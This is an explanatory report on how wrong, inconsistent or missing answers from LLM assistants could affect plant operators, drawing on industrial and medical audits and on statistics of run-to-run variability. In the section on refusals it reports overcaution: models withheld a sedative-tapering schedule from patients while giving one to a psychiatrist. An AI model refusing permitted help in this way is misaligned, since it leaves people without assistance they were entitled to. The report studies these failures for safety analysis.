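Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, tested more cases. When an operator asks their assistant about a sample of plant data, the language model calls a neural network trained to diagnose faults. If the network gives one fault a probability of at least 95%, the assistant reports that fault. Otherwise it calls a group of networks, reports how their predictions are divided, and lists the alternatives.

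The data came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare diagnostic methods. It has 52 measured variables and 21 types of fault. Liang and Sin wrote 100 questions, half about clear cases and half about uncertain ones, and tested ten language models on them. No operators took part. Another language model graded the answers, giving one point for naming the right fault first, half a point for listing it as an alternative, and nothing otherwise.

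The best models averaged about 0.83. The researchers attribute this limit to the neural networks, since an assistant that only reports the results of its tools can't be more accurate than those tools. A better language model would therefore not raise the limit in this design. Using the tools protects against fabrication (content that a model states as fact with no basis in its sources or in the world), but the assistant repeats the tools' mistakes.

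The half points make it difficult to turn the score into an error rate. An average of 0.83 over 100 questions could mean 83 right answers and 17 complete misses, or 66 right answers and 34 in which the right fault was only an alternative. The share of answers with the wrong fault in first place could therefore be from 17% to 34%. In one example, the assistant named fault 15 first with about 30% confidence, and suggested faults 21 and 9 as alternatives. The answer scored half a point for accuracy, so fault 15 was wrong, but the grader gave the report five out of five for quality. That may be fair, because the assistant stated its uncertainty and advised the operator to check for both of the most likely faults. Only a test with people could show whether an operator would make those checks or simply treat the plant for fault 15.

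Human Progress' *Nuclear Power Is Back and Now AI Can Help Manage the Reactors* describes a similar division of tasks in PRO-AID, a tool from Argonne National Laboratory. PRO-AID monitors a plant and diagnoses faults with automated reasoning, and a language model explains them to staff.

*Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a Korean system that can act as well as advise. It connects a language model to documents, a predictive module and the functions of a reactor simulator, so that the model can carry out commands and adjust operating settings. In the first of two experiments, the agent had to deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and control the reaction. In the second, it had to write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. Both experiments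 tested whether the agent could do the task, so they provide no error rate for people working with it. If such an agent ran a real plant, people would supervise its actions rather than judge its advice, and an analyst would have to define different human failure events.

Security may limit which models a plant can use. Liang and Sin note that many critical chemical facilities run their control systems on networks with no internet connection, which rules out commercial models that run in the cloud. In their test, models with downloadable weights did worse than the commercial ones, although the gap has since narrowed for the best of them. *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications*, a 2025 report from the Swedish research body Energiforsk, proposed a pilot study of using language models to search documents while keeping data secure and complying with industry rules. Results from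 the newest cloud models may therefore be a poor guide to the assistant a particular crew uses.

### What the GAINE framework would evaluate

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear research, has proposed a way to decide which tests a language model needs before and after a plant adopts it. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, adapted it from an earlier framework for evaluating control rooms. It divides the life of a system into four phases and asks three kinds of question in each:

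| Phase | Verification: is it built correctly? | Validation: does it work as intended? | Benchmarking: how does it compare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Are the data correct? | Do they represent real use? | Are they as good and as complete as other data? |
| Development | Are the model and its training correct? | Can the model do the task? | Is it better than earlier versions and competitors? |
| Deployment | Does the system stay within its limits? | Does it help users with real tasks? | Is it better than previous releases? |
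| Monitoring | Does it still run as intended? | Does it still work for users? | Has its performance drifted? |

Each of the twelve cells has an automated test and a test that involves people. For an assistant that advises on tube ruptures, an automated test might compare its answers with a list of correct ones. Experts would then judge whether the answers were complete and look for plausible errors that the automated test had missed. A plant might need to run all the tests for a new tool used in safety-critical work, but only a few for a minor update to a proven system.

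Boring and colleagues applied parts of the framework to MIRACLE, a small language model that finds and summarises information in the NRC's public documents. They compared two versions, one whose nuclear training replaced its general knowledge and one that kept its general knowledge and added nuclear material. They tested accuracy and users' trust. Automated scores did not always agree with the human evaluations, and a model that did well on standard tests could still have shortcomings when people used it.

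The human tests in the deployment phase are the most relevant to human reliability analysis, since they involve users doing their own work. But GAINE identifies categories of test and leaves the choice of measures to later guidance. A plant could count a survey asking staff whether they found the assistant helpful as user testing, though it would reveal almost nothing about errors. To estimate a human error probability (HEP), testers would have to include cases in which the assistant was wrong and record what users did next.

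### Missing data on operator errors

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published error rate for reactor operators, process-plant operators or aircraft technicians who act on a language model's answers. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (June 2025) reviewed 41 human-factors papers for Idaho National Laboratory in *Trustworthiness and Trust* and concluded that nobody had yet studied how the risks of running a nuclear plant affect trust in language models. They were running experiments on whether colour-coding an answer by confidence changes people's behaviour, trust and eye movements, and planned to compare university students with laboratory employees. These experiments may show which displays help people notice errors, but neither group is a good substitute for a licensed crew.

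A year later, Bye still listed it as an open question whether operators would trust a language model when it was wrong or distrust it when it was right. Bye's main conclusion was that AI should not be used in safety systems or the control loop without human oversight and control. Bye also advised designers to test teams of people and AI in simulated conditions before plants use them.

A simulator experiment could be fairly small if the effect of wrong advice is large. In the Halden study, fourteen crews were enough to reveal the effect of disguising a tube rupture, and a similar number could show whether a wrong answer from an assistant has as large an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%, researchers would need more than 700 runs with the assistant and as many without it.

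Training simulators might eventually supply runs on that scale, because licensed crews already practise in them regularly. Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a system could give operators good and bad advice at random to keep them alert. This would be hard to justify in a working control room, but in a simulator instructors would know which answers were wrong and could count how often crews followed them. Crews who expected planted errors would probably check more carefully than on an ordinary shift, so the measured error rate would tend to be too low.

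## Types of wrong answer and the human errors they can cause

Researchers planning a simulator experiment in which an assistant gives wrong answers would first need a list of the kinds of wrong answer to include. Human reliability analysts need the same list to decide which human errors to model. Most of the evidence for this list comes from medicine, where researchers have checked thousands of statements written by language models. Many of these researchers checked summaries of consultations rather than advice. Summaries are easier to grade because a transcript shows what the model should have written.

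### Sorting errors by what the operator would do

A model's reliability is usually measured as the share of its answers that contain any hallucination, which counts a false page number the same as a false dose. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) sorted errors by what a clinician who acted on them would do. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions about orthodontics. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, most often a reference the researchers could not verify. Only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed account of a protocol that does not exist.

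Both rates probably overstate everyday error, because 45 of the questions deliberately included something fictitious. The models' rates ranged from 73% to 100% on the broad measure but only from 10% to 16% on the narrow one, so a plant that chose an assistant by its overall hallucination rate might mostly be choosing the one with the best references.

Sorting wrong answers by the operator action they can cause suits human reliability analysis, because its risk models are made up of actions and equipment failures. The classification below has eight types, some of which also appear outside medicine. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which covers AI agents in industrial work, includes categories for skipped steps and for references to nonexistent equipment. The links between the types and operator actions are inferences, because the audits graded text rather than what operators did.

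| Type of wrong answer | What the operator might do | Kind of error | Independent evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact or source | Act on a reading, limit or past event that does not exist | Usually commission | The instrument itself; the original document |
| Right procedure for the wrong equipment or revision | Work on healthy equipment, or follow outdated steps | Commission, often with an omission on the right equipment | Equipment labels; the plant's register of current revisions |
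| Missing step or caution | Stop too early, or take a step without its precaution | Omission, or commission if the missing caution makes a step harmful | The full written procedure |
| Wrong value, unit of measurement or order | Set the wrong limit, or take a step too soon | Commission | The source table; a separate calculation |
| Planned action reported as done | Skip the action | Omission | Valve position indicators; the work log |
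| True but irrelevant answer | Spend time on the wrong problem | Omission, through delay | Active alarms that the answer does not explain |
| Unwarranted confidence | Skip checks, or commit to one diagnosis | Either, depending on the underlying error | Readings that would differ if another diagnosis were right |
| Refusal, empty answer or delay | Wait, ask again, or continue without help | Omission | A clock; the written procedure |

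Fabricated sources can look convincing. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 in March 2026 by requesting references on ten topics in neurological intensive care, with web search turned off. Two specialists checked all 300 references and found that 85 (28.3%) did not exist. Three of the 85 had an identifier that resolved correctly, so a reader who checked only the link could mistake them for real sources. An assistant that searches a plant's own documents should invent fewer sources, but the operator still has to open the cited document to see whether it supports the answer.

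The nearest medical equivalent of naming the wrong steam generator is naming the wrong side of the body. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, researchers used small models to summarise reports of operations that remove clots from brain arteries. Naming the wrong side accounted for 45% of all hallucinations, possibly because such reports mention left and right so often. Plant documents also repeat near-identical equipment names. More capable systems may rarely make this mistake, though. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes, which write a clinical note from a recording or transcript of the consultation. A search specifically for confusions of left and right found only 4 of their 618 confirmed errors. They found more cases of plans recorded as completed work. For example, one note recorded a heart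 tracing as done that day when the patient still had to arrange it with reception.

An assistant can recommend the right treatment at a dangerous time. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, asked GPT-3.5 for a plan to treat cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection that often affects people with HIV. It recommended starting HIV drugs within two weeks of the antifungal treatment, although a trial had found that starting so early increases deaths. When they asked GPT-4 to check the plan, it approved the plan and then cited a World Health Organization guideline that strongly recommends against starting so early. Both models are now old, but a newer pair could still share a mistake, so an analyst should not assume that a second model provides independent evidence.

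Missing steps are especially hard for a second model to find because there is no wrong sentence to flag. The team that audited the scribes tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) by having language models score pairs of notes that differed by one deliberate error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the models' ability to score the flawed note lower was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts the note should contain and then looked for each one, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions. A written procedure gives a control-room crew such a list in advance, which is a good reason to keep it open while using an assistant.

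Unwarranted confidence is about how the assistant words an answer, so it can accompany any of the other errors. Allaf and Ozcan treat a lack of hedging as a modifier, not as a type of false content. An analyst could do the same and use it to adjust the probability that an operator acts on a wrong value or a fabricated reading, because entering it as a separate error would count the same answer twice.

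### Three wrong answers during a tube rupture

Suppose generator A has the broken tube, and the crew asks an assistant how to isolate the leaking generator. The assistant gives the correct steps but with the valve numbers for generator B. A crew that follows them isolates B, an error of commission, and fails to isolate A, an error of omission. The rising water level in A and the radiation monitors on its steam line could reveal the mistake. In the harder Halden scenario, however, the usual radiation signals were missing, and half the crews failed even without misleading advice. Crews would therefore have less evidence that an answer was wrong in such a rupture, when they would most want help.

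The second example is a missing step. The assistant names the right generator and lists its main steam and feedwater valves, but leaves out a smaller line that carries steam from the generator to a turbine-driven pump. Every step on the list is correct. The crew completes the list and believes the generator is isolated, while radioactive steam continues to escape through the pump's exhaust. Comparing the list with the written procedure would reveal the omission, and the generator's pressure might also keep falling when it should hold steady.

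A slow or irrelevant answer can cause a failure even if the crew does everything else correctly. Suppose the crew has 30 minutes to isolate the generator, and the time they need is normally distributed with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 5. The chance of running out of time (Pt in IDHEAS-ECA) is about 2%. If consulting the assistant adds five minutes and saves none, the chance rises to about 16%. Good advice can also make the crew run out of time if it takes too long to understand. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) includes this failure in an invented example of software that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers.

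### How often the errors occur and how serious they are

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies. It also cites a review in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risk to patients.

The lowest figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, in which Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested ways to improve their own note-writing product. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes by running each of 18 set-ups on 25 primary-care consultations. Fifty doctors graded the notes, with two checking each sentence and a senior clinician settling disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected.

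In a study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), 84 of them major. Hallucinations included statements that reversed what the patient or doctor had said, and only 43% were outright fabrications. The notes left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major. The researchers concluded that hallucinations were more likely to cause harm, since 44% were major, compared with 17% of omissions. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that there were about 64 major omissions and 19 major hallucinations per 100 notes.

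These rates depended heavily on the instructions given to the model. In one series of experiments, better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none in 25 notes. A general error rate for GPT-4 would therefore be of little use to an analyst, who needs the rate for the set-up the plant will use.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested advice, which is closer to what an operator would get from an assistant. They based 100 cases on questions primary-care doctors had sent to specialists, and compiled 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three doctors rated the benefit or harm of each action. An AI system made an omission error if it failed to recommend an appropriate action, and a commission error if it recommended an inappropriate one. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three doctors had given the action the most extreme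 rating. An automated grader compared the systems' advice with these ratings, and agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with one another.

Wu and colleagues compared 20 language models and four medical search tools in the version of their study with tests from mid-2026. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and the medical search tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Even the worst system did better than taking no action, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Wu and colleagues note that the grader often marked an action as missing when the advice implied it without stating it, and that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The rates describe what could happen if a doctor treated the advice as a complete plan.

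Omissions were less prominent in the audit of commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues used recorded and scripted consultations to produce 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors, then it and GPT-5.5 tried to refute the 5,898 most important candidates. GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. This left 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3%). In blind checks of small samples, a doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Wrong content made up 33% of the errors, additions 29% and omissions 23%. One note recorded half the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had specified, and others described physical examinations when the consultation was by telephone.

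Earlier audits, mostly with human reviewers, found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method could account for the gap. They had told the reviewing models to reject any candidate error they could defensibly reject. When they gave one model a more lenient instruction for a sample of 1,295 candidates, it confirmed 79% of them, up from 9%. But omissions rose only to 28% of the confirmed errors, from 24% under the full strict review, so the strictness of the review explains little of the gap. The search may explain more, since ten of its eleven targeted passes were for something other than omissions.

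Refusals and empty answers can also do harm. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) collected 3,600 answers from six models to 60 medical scenarios, most designed so that excessive caution could hurt the patient. Many scenarios came in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. Claude Opus refused to give a patient a schedule for coming off a sedative, but gave one to a psychiatrist who described a similar case. The five models that Gringras could compare all withheld more from patients, so professional operators may meet fewer refusals than the public.

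The sixth model, GPT-5.2, returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions, although it always answered the patients. Nearly all the empty answers had reached the length limit that Gringras had set. A plant would have to test the assistant on realistic technical questions to discover this problem, but could then probably prevent it by raising the limit.

None of these audits tracked whether the errors hurt patients, so the comparison between omissions and fabrications concerns potential harm. Omissions accounted for most of the serious errors in both Asgari and colleagues' notes and Wu and colleagues' advice. In the notes, a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was, but fewer than half of the hallucinations were fabrications. Wu and colleagues did not measure fabrications separately. Other results are less clear. For emergency stroke treatment, *A Multiagent Large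 Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports an omission rate of 38.5% and a hallucination rate of 33.6% for language models working alone. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a small study at a Japanese hospital, reviewers found 19 hallucinations, ten of them major, and only one omission, which was also major.

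Wrong content might cause a larger share of the harm in a control room than in Wu and colleagues' cases, which were open-ended questions with no complete list of correct actions for the doctor to consult. A reactor crew has a written procedure for a tube rupture, so it is more likely to notice when the assistant omits a step, provided that it still reads the procedure. Omissions would matter most in tasks such as troubleshooting an unfamiliar fault, where the assistant's list may be the only one the operator has.

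### Three proposed human failure events

*Human Reliability Analysis*, a wiki entry on AI-assisted nuclear operations, proposes three new human failure events (HFEs):

- The operator acts on a wrong recommendation.
- The operator rejects a correct recommendation.
- The operator accepts fabricated information as fact.

Under this proposal, each event needs its own method of quantification, and all values so far are illustrative.

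Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are distinct errors, since a single recommendation can't be both right and wrong. An answer with several steps can lead to both if the crew follows a wrong step and skips a right one. Accepting a fabrication overlaps with following wrong advice. If an assistant gives a made-up high radiation reading for generator B and recommends isolating B, and the crew does so, the crew has both accepted a fabrication and followed wrong advice, but the plant has suffered only one failure.

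Suppose that in 1,000 tube ruptures, an assistant names the wrong generator 50 times, 30 times because of a fabricated reading and 20 times for other reasons. The crew acts on 10 of the 30 and 6 of the 20, so the probability of following wrong advice is 0.016. In another 40 ruptures, the advice is right but cites a fabricated reference, which the crew believes but which doesn't change what it does. The crew has therefore accepted 50 fabrications (10 readings and 40 references), a probability of 0.050. An analyst who added the two probabilities would get 0.066, about four times the true probability of a harmful action.

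Accepting a fabrication is therefore better treated as a cause of an HFE than as an HFE itself. It can lead a crew to follow wrong advice, reject right advice, or leave a valve open because the assistant said that someone had already shut it. If it leads to none of these, it has no effect on the plant and does not belong in the risk model. *Report 5*, a summary of related work on the same website, supports this reading. It classes automation bias as a way decisionmaking can fail in IDHEAS-ECA, and its version of ATHEANA treats advice that makes a wrong action look right as an error-forcing context.

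The same reasoning applies to the other two proposals. If the crew isolates the wrong generator on an assistant's advice, the risk model already contains the resulting human failure event (HFE), "crew fails to identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator in the time available". Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are two new ways for this event to occur. An analyst would need a new HFE only where advice could prompt a harmful action whose consequences the model omits, such as the loss of cooling from a healthy generator.

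The three proposals also leave out missing steps and delay. In the example of the pump's steam line, every step on the assistant's list was correct, so the crew did not act on a wrong recommendation, reject anything or believe a fabrication. Omissions accounted for most of the severe errors in the best available test of medical advice. An analyst could cover these cases by adding reliance on incomplete advice and time lost to the assistant as causes of the existing HFE.

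## Different answers to the same question

Error rates such as these are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether an assistant that gave a crew the wrong valve numbers would give the same wrong numbers if the crew asked again. Run-to-run variability, the differences between a model's answers to the same question, affects how testers should measure errors and whether asking twice is a useful check.

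### Why the answer changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30% after the words "the leaking generator is". At a temperature of 1, the software picks B 30% of the time. At 0.5, it squares the odds of A against B, changing them from 7:3 to 49:9, so it picks B about 16% of the time. At 0, it always picks the most probable token, which here is A.

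A temperature of zero should therefore produce the same answer every time, but usually doesn't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits gets 1,000 if it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, because it rounds 1,004 down both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes the order of the additions. An operator's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

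*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers asked a large open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so the experiment shows variation in the text but not in the facts. When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed processing. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

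A plant that runs its own server could use this fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a free program for running language models. Users of cloud models depend on the provider for such a fix. Anthropic warns in documentation quoted in *GYROval* (2026) that even at temperature zero "identical inputs may produce different outputs". Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, don't let users set the temperature to zero. According to *M-GATE* (2026), repeated runs at fixed settings can move a model's accuracy by a few percentage points, and reasoning models vary most because their longer outputs give an early difference more room to grow.

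In ordinary use, the input often changes too, and the wording of a question can affect how consistent the answers are as well as what they say. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, researchers repeatedly asked models how urgently patients needed care and measured agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 with the usual instructions but 0.66 with instructions modelled on one theory of human reasoning. Lowering the temperature made little difference.

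Earlier messages are also part of the input, so two people who ask an identical question in different conversations give the model different text. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that small differences compound from turn to turn, even at temperature zero. Retrieved documents can differ as well. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, which tested GPT-5.5 with web search in July 2026, used identical instructions for every case but warned that the websites might change. A plant would want an assistant's answer to change after a procedure is revised, but not because the search happened to find a different passage. A change of model version calls for a new test.

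### Dangerous answers that appear only sometimes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant clinical test in *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*. They gave 54 difficult cases from a Chinese emergency department to six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each case three times, at least a day apart, in new sessions with default settings. Two emergency physicians graded the 972 answers without knowing which model had written them, and judged 44 (4.5%) dangerous.

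Most of these dangerous answers did not recur every time the model was asked. A model gave at least one dangerous answer in 34 of the 324 combinations of model and case, but all three answers were dangerous in only three of these. In one case, the patient appeared to have a stroke but had a tear in the main artery from the heart, for which drugs that prevent clotting can be fatal. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Pro each handled this case correctly twice and recommended such drugs once. Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 gave dangerous answers all three times. A tester who asked DeepSeek R1 once would have had a two in three chance of concluding that it was safe on this case.

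Liu and colleagues attribute 75% of the variance in the answers' scores to differences between runs. That figure is probably too high, because the two physicians often disagreed about scores, and some of their disagreement would look like variation between runs. The count of dangerous answers is more reliable, since the physicians, judging independently, agreed on 41 of the 44.

Other studies of open-ended medical advice also found large differences. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* reports that ChatGPT-5 gave fully consistent recommendations on only 37.2% of gynaecological cancer cases when researchers repeated them on the same day. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review, cites 32% consistency for ChatGPT in a study of 362 breast cancer patients, but 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on head and neck cancers. The studies may have used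 different standards for consistency.

Answers vary less when the options are fixed. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* reports asking GPT-5 eight multiple-choice or rating questions about a scientific paper, 30 times each. Six of the eight got the same answer every time. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote tests for 43 software requirements in each of three runs. About 96% of its output succeeded in each run, but the number of valid tests differed between runs for ten requirements.

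A model can get similar average scores on repeated runs while changing many of its answers. In *Performance of large language models*, GPT-3.5 took the same 335-question exam on radiation and cancer biology five times and scored between 60% and 62%, but it changed between 21% and 33% of its answers from one attempt to the next. In a newer test, *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, three runs had similar averages, but any two disagreed on 3% to 5% of 408 classifications.

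### Newer models are not clearly steadier

*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) asked 22 OpenAI models about 45 patients ten times each at a temperature of 1. The models had to choose between emergency care, a routine appointment and self-care. Agreement between runs, on the same kind of scale as before, was 0.84 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.71 for GPT-4o, 0.96 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for GPT-5 with reasoning. For GPT-5.2 it was 0.93 without reasoning and 0.85 with it.

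This record is uneven partly because a poor model can be very consistent. GPT-3.5 Turbo's advice was never right in 49% of cases, and sometimes right and sometimes wrong in only 11%. The later o4-mini-high was never right in 9% of cases, but sometimes right and sometimes wrong in 44%. A model that improves on a difficult question may go from always wrong to sometimes wrong before it becomes reliable.

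Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, which carry out tasks themselves, so the results may not apply directly to assistants. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where possible. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

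Their consistency score for a task is (2p - 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 and an even split scores 0. In the team's updated results, on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the four most accurate agents averaged 0.81 to 0.87. The least accurate, which completed only 17% of tasks, scored 0.80 because it failed so consistently. On the more open-ended of the two sets of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors. Newer models have since appeared, and a plant would have to test the one it intends to use.

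### What a second asking is worth

Consider two assistants that are each wrong 10% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of being wrong on every question. The second is always wrong on one question in ten and always right on the rest. If a tester asks each of them 100 questions twice, in independent conversations, these are the expected results:

| | Every question wrong in 10% of runs | One question in ten always wrong |
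|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the first run | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answers in the second run | 10 | 10 |
| Questions wrong both times | 1 | 10 |
| Variance within questions | 0.09 | 0 |
| Variance between questions | 0 | 0.09 |

The two assistants have the same error rate, but when an operator asks the same question twice, the second assistant is ten times as likely to be wrong both times. Asking again is therefore a good check on the first assistant but useless with the second.

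Real assistants fall between these extremes. Let p be the probability that an assistant gets a particular question wrong, and q the average of p over all questions. Two independent askings of that question are both wrong with probability p². The average of p² is q² plus the variance of p between questions. Dividing that variance by the total variance, q(1 - q), gives a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for the first assistant in the table and 1 for the second. So

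P(both wrong) = q² + ρ x q x (1 - q)

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this correlation for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two sets of instructions and five runs of each at a low temperature of 0.3. The median was 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. With that correlation and an error rate of 10%, two answers to the same question would both be wrong 7.7% of the time. After one wrong answer, the chance of a second would be 77%, compared with 55% at SPAR-H's "high" level of dependence.

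Liu and colleagues' results imply a weaker correlation. Of the 34 combinations of case and model with a dangerous answer, 27 had one in three runs, four had two and three had three. Someone who got a dangerous answer and checked another of the three runs would have found a second dangerous answer about 30% of the time. Two runs would both give dangerous answers 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% if every case and model had the same risk, so ρ is about 0.26. The difference from Zhou and colleagues' figure may be due to the task, the temperature or the rarity of dangerous answers, so an analyst can't safely use a value from another setting.

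A test with one run per scenario can't measure the correlation either. Each result is either right or wrong, and both assistants in the table would give about ten wrong answers in 100. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the general rule that the total variance is the variance between questions plus the average variance within them. One run per question shows only the total. To separate the two parts, testers have to repeat the same questions under the same conditions and report how many runs of each scenario were wrong, rather than only an overall average.

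Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a rough estimate of the two parts. More runs did little to improve the measurement of average accuracy. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, so testers would do better to add new problems. But a human failure event concerns a particular scenario, such as a tube rupture, and three runs could easily miss a rare dangerous answer to it. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* recommends repeating high-risk questions at least three to five times, on different dates if possible. Far more runs are needed to support a claim that the error probability is very small.

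Repeated runs also matter for choosing an assistant. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which used 30 runs per set-up, the best model beat its closest rival in only 88% of direct comparisons. A plant that ran each model once could choose the weaker one.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the problem. If an assistant would choose the wrong generator in 30% of runs at the first uncertain word, a temperature of zero makes it right almost every time, but if it would choose the wrong one in 70% of runs, it becomes wrong almost every time. Miller, whose work on the statistics of model testing is quoted in *GYROval*, warns that lowering the temperature may just turn variation between answers to the same question into variation between questions. The answers are then easier to reproduce, but asking again reveals fewer mistakes.

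### Disagreement as a warning sign

An operator could ask every question twice, in separate conversations, and check the instruments more carefully whenever the answers differed. Suppose that the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and that any two wrong answers agree. If errors in the two conversations were uncorrelated, the second answer would expose 90% of wrong first answers and raise a false alarm on 10% of right ones. At Zhou and colleagues' median correlation, it would expose only 23% of wrong first answers and raise a false alarm on about 3% of right ones. At a correlation of 1, it would expose no wrong answers.

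Software can repeat the question for the operator. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answer each question about a medical image 15 times at a temperature of 1. The model then grouped answers with the same meaning, so that differences in wording alone would not count as disagreement. Entropy, a measure of spread, is zero if all 15 answers fall into one group and rises as they scatter over more groups. A display could show the operator one answer, with a warning if the entropy is high.

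Comparing repeated answers works well on some narrow tasks. In *Harmonizing organ-at-risk structure names using open-source large language models*, DeepSeek R1 assigned standard names to organs outlined for radiotherapy. Disagreement between its answers caught 73% of the wrong names with no false alarms, and was more closely related to errors than the model's stated confidence was. A plant could plausibly use this method to match equipment names, but names are much easier to compare than diagnoses or lists of steps.

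Repeated sampling fails to catch errors that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more samples for each science or trivia question that a model had answered wrongly, then separated the errors it repeated every time from those that changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at telling changeable errors from right answers, but only 0.36 to 0.54 at telling repeated errors from right answers. Larger models made fewer changeable errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. These were open models from 2024, much weaker than current ones. If the pattern still holds, repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

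Consistency mostly did not predict accuracy in another large test. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, collected 100 answers for every combination of 608 medical cases, five sets of instructions and three models. They compared GPT-4's consistency on exam questions with physicians' earlier grades and found no significant relationship for four of the five sets. But they measured the similarity of whole responses, so two long answers with different diagnoses could have scored as similar. A system that warns operators about inconsistent answers would need to compare the parts that determine what operators do, such as the generator named and the valves to be shut.

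Taking a majority vote is less useful than showing the disagreement. When Kopka and colleagues replaced each model's ten answers with the most common one, average accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. A vote also hides the minority answer, which might be right and could prompt the operator to check another instrument.

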